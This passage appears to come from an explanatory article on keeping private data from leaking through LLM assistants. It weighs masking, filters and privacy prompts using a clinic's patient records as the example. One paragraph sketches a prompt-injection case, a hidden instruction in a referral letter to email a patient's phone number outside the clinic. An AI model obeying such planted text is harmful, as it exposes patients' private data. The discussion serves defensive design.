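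The other versions started with less information. In "Practical", the software was told which fields were private but used text recognition to locate them in the image. "Auto" also used a language model to decide which text was private. Both privacy and task accuracy were lower than with Oracle. Inaccurate masks left parts of some private values visible and covered other text that the task needed. Some masked areas were also too small for a readable placeholder.

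*TRAP* describes these losses as an engineering problem that better text recognition should solve. This is plausible for misplaced masks, but deciding what counts as private requires judgement. A model that fails to recognise a private detail in a letter will leave it unmasked, and the same kind of failure defeats privacy instructions.

The clinic would be in the Oracle position for its patient database, where each field has a label. It would be closer to Auto for a scanned referral letter, which might mention Keller's diagnosis in the middle of a paragraph.

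Isolation also moves some of the risk to the tools. Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to email Keller's telephone number to an outside address. The model has only the placeholder, but if the email tool replaces placeholders with real values, it will send the real number. *TRAP* measured only what models wrote in reply to questions, so it did not test this risk. The clinic would need rules in its software about which tools may use each value and where they may send it.

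The method doesn't work when the model has to reason about the private value. *TRAP*'s tasks only require a model to copy values into tools, but an assistant that sees only a placeholder for Keller's diagnosis cannot decide whether she should fast before a blood test. The clinic could build a tool that reads the diagnosis and returns only the advice. That would protect the full record, but the advice could still reveal something about her illness.

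Summarizing or translating a medical letter is harder still, because the private content is part of the text the model must process. Isolation also can't remove a conclusion that isn't written in any field. In the expense-report example from Qiao and colleagues, a program that masks private fields would not flag the restaurant charge, the lunch or the recruiter's name, because each looks harmless. For the same reason, they argue that output filters and access controls on individual tools are a poor fit for this problem.

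### What remains for the prompt to do

A privacy instruction is most useful for information that the model has to read and might disclose by accident. It takes a few lines of text and requires no access to the model's weights, so it works on proprietary models that a developer cannot train. In the scenarios from Tamber and colleagues, where nobody was trying to extract information, the instruction made every proprietary model leak less often. That reduction is worthwhile even if an attacker could get around the instruction.

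Prompts can also limit the damage when other defences fail. Estimates from the encoding study suggest that prompts are especially useful alongside a filter, because they reduce leaks that the filter cannot detect. Deep and colleagues also tested combined defences without an output filter, and these kept every complete secret from appearing in readable form, although that result supports combining defences more than it supports the prompt itself.

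The clinic could therefore leave the diagnosis out of the assistant's input when the task is only to move an appointment, and replace the telephone number with a placeholder. An exact-match filter could catch a number that got through by mistake. If the assistant needs the diagnosis to give advice, the clinic has no equally strong protection for it and would have to rely on a detailed privacy instruction and a capable model. It should also require visitors to prove who they are before the software loads the record.
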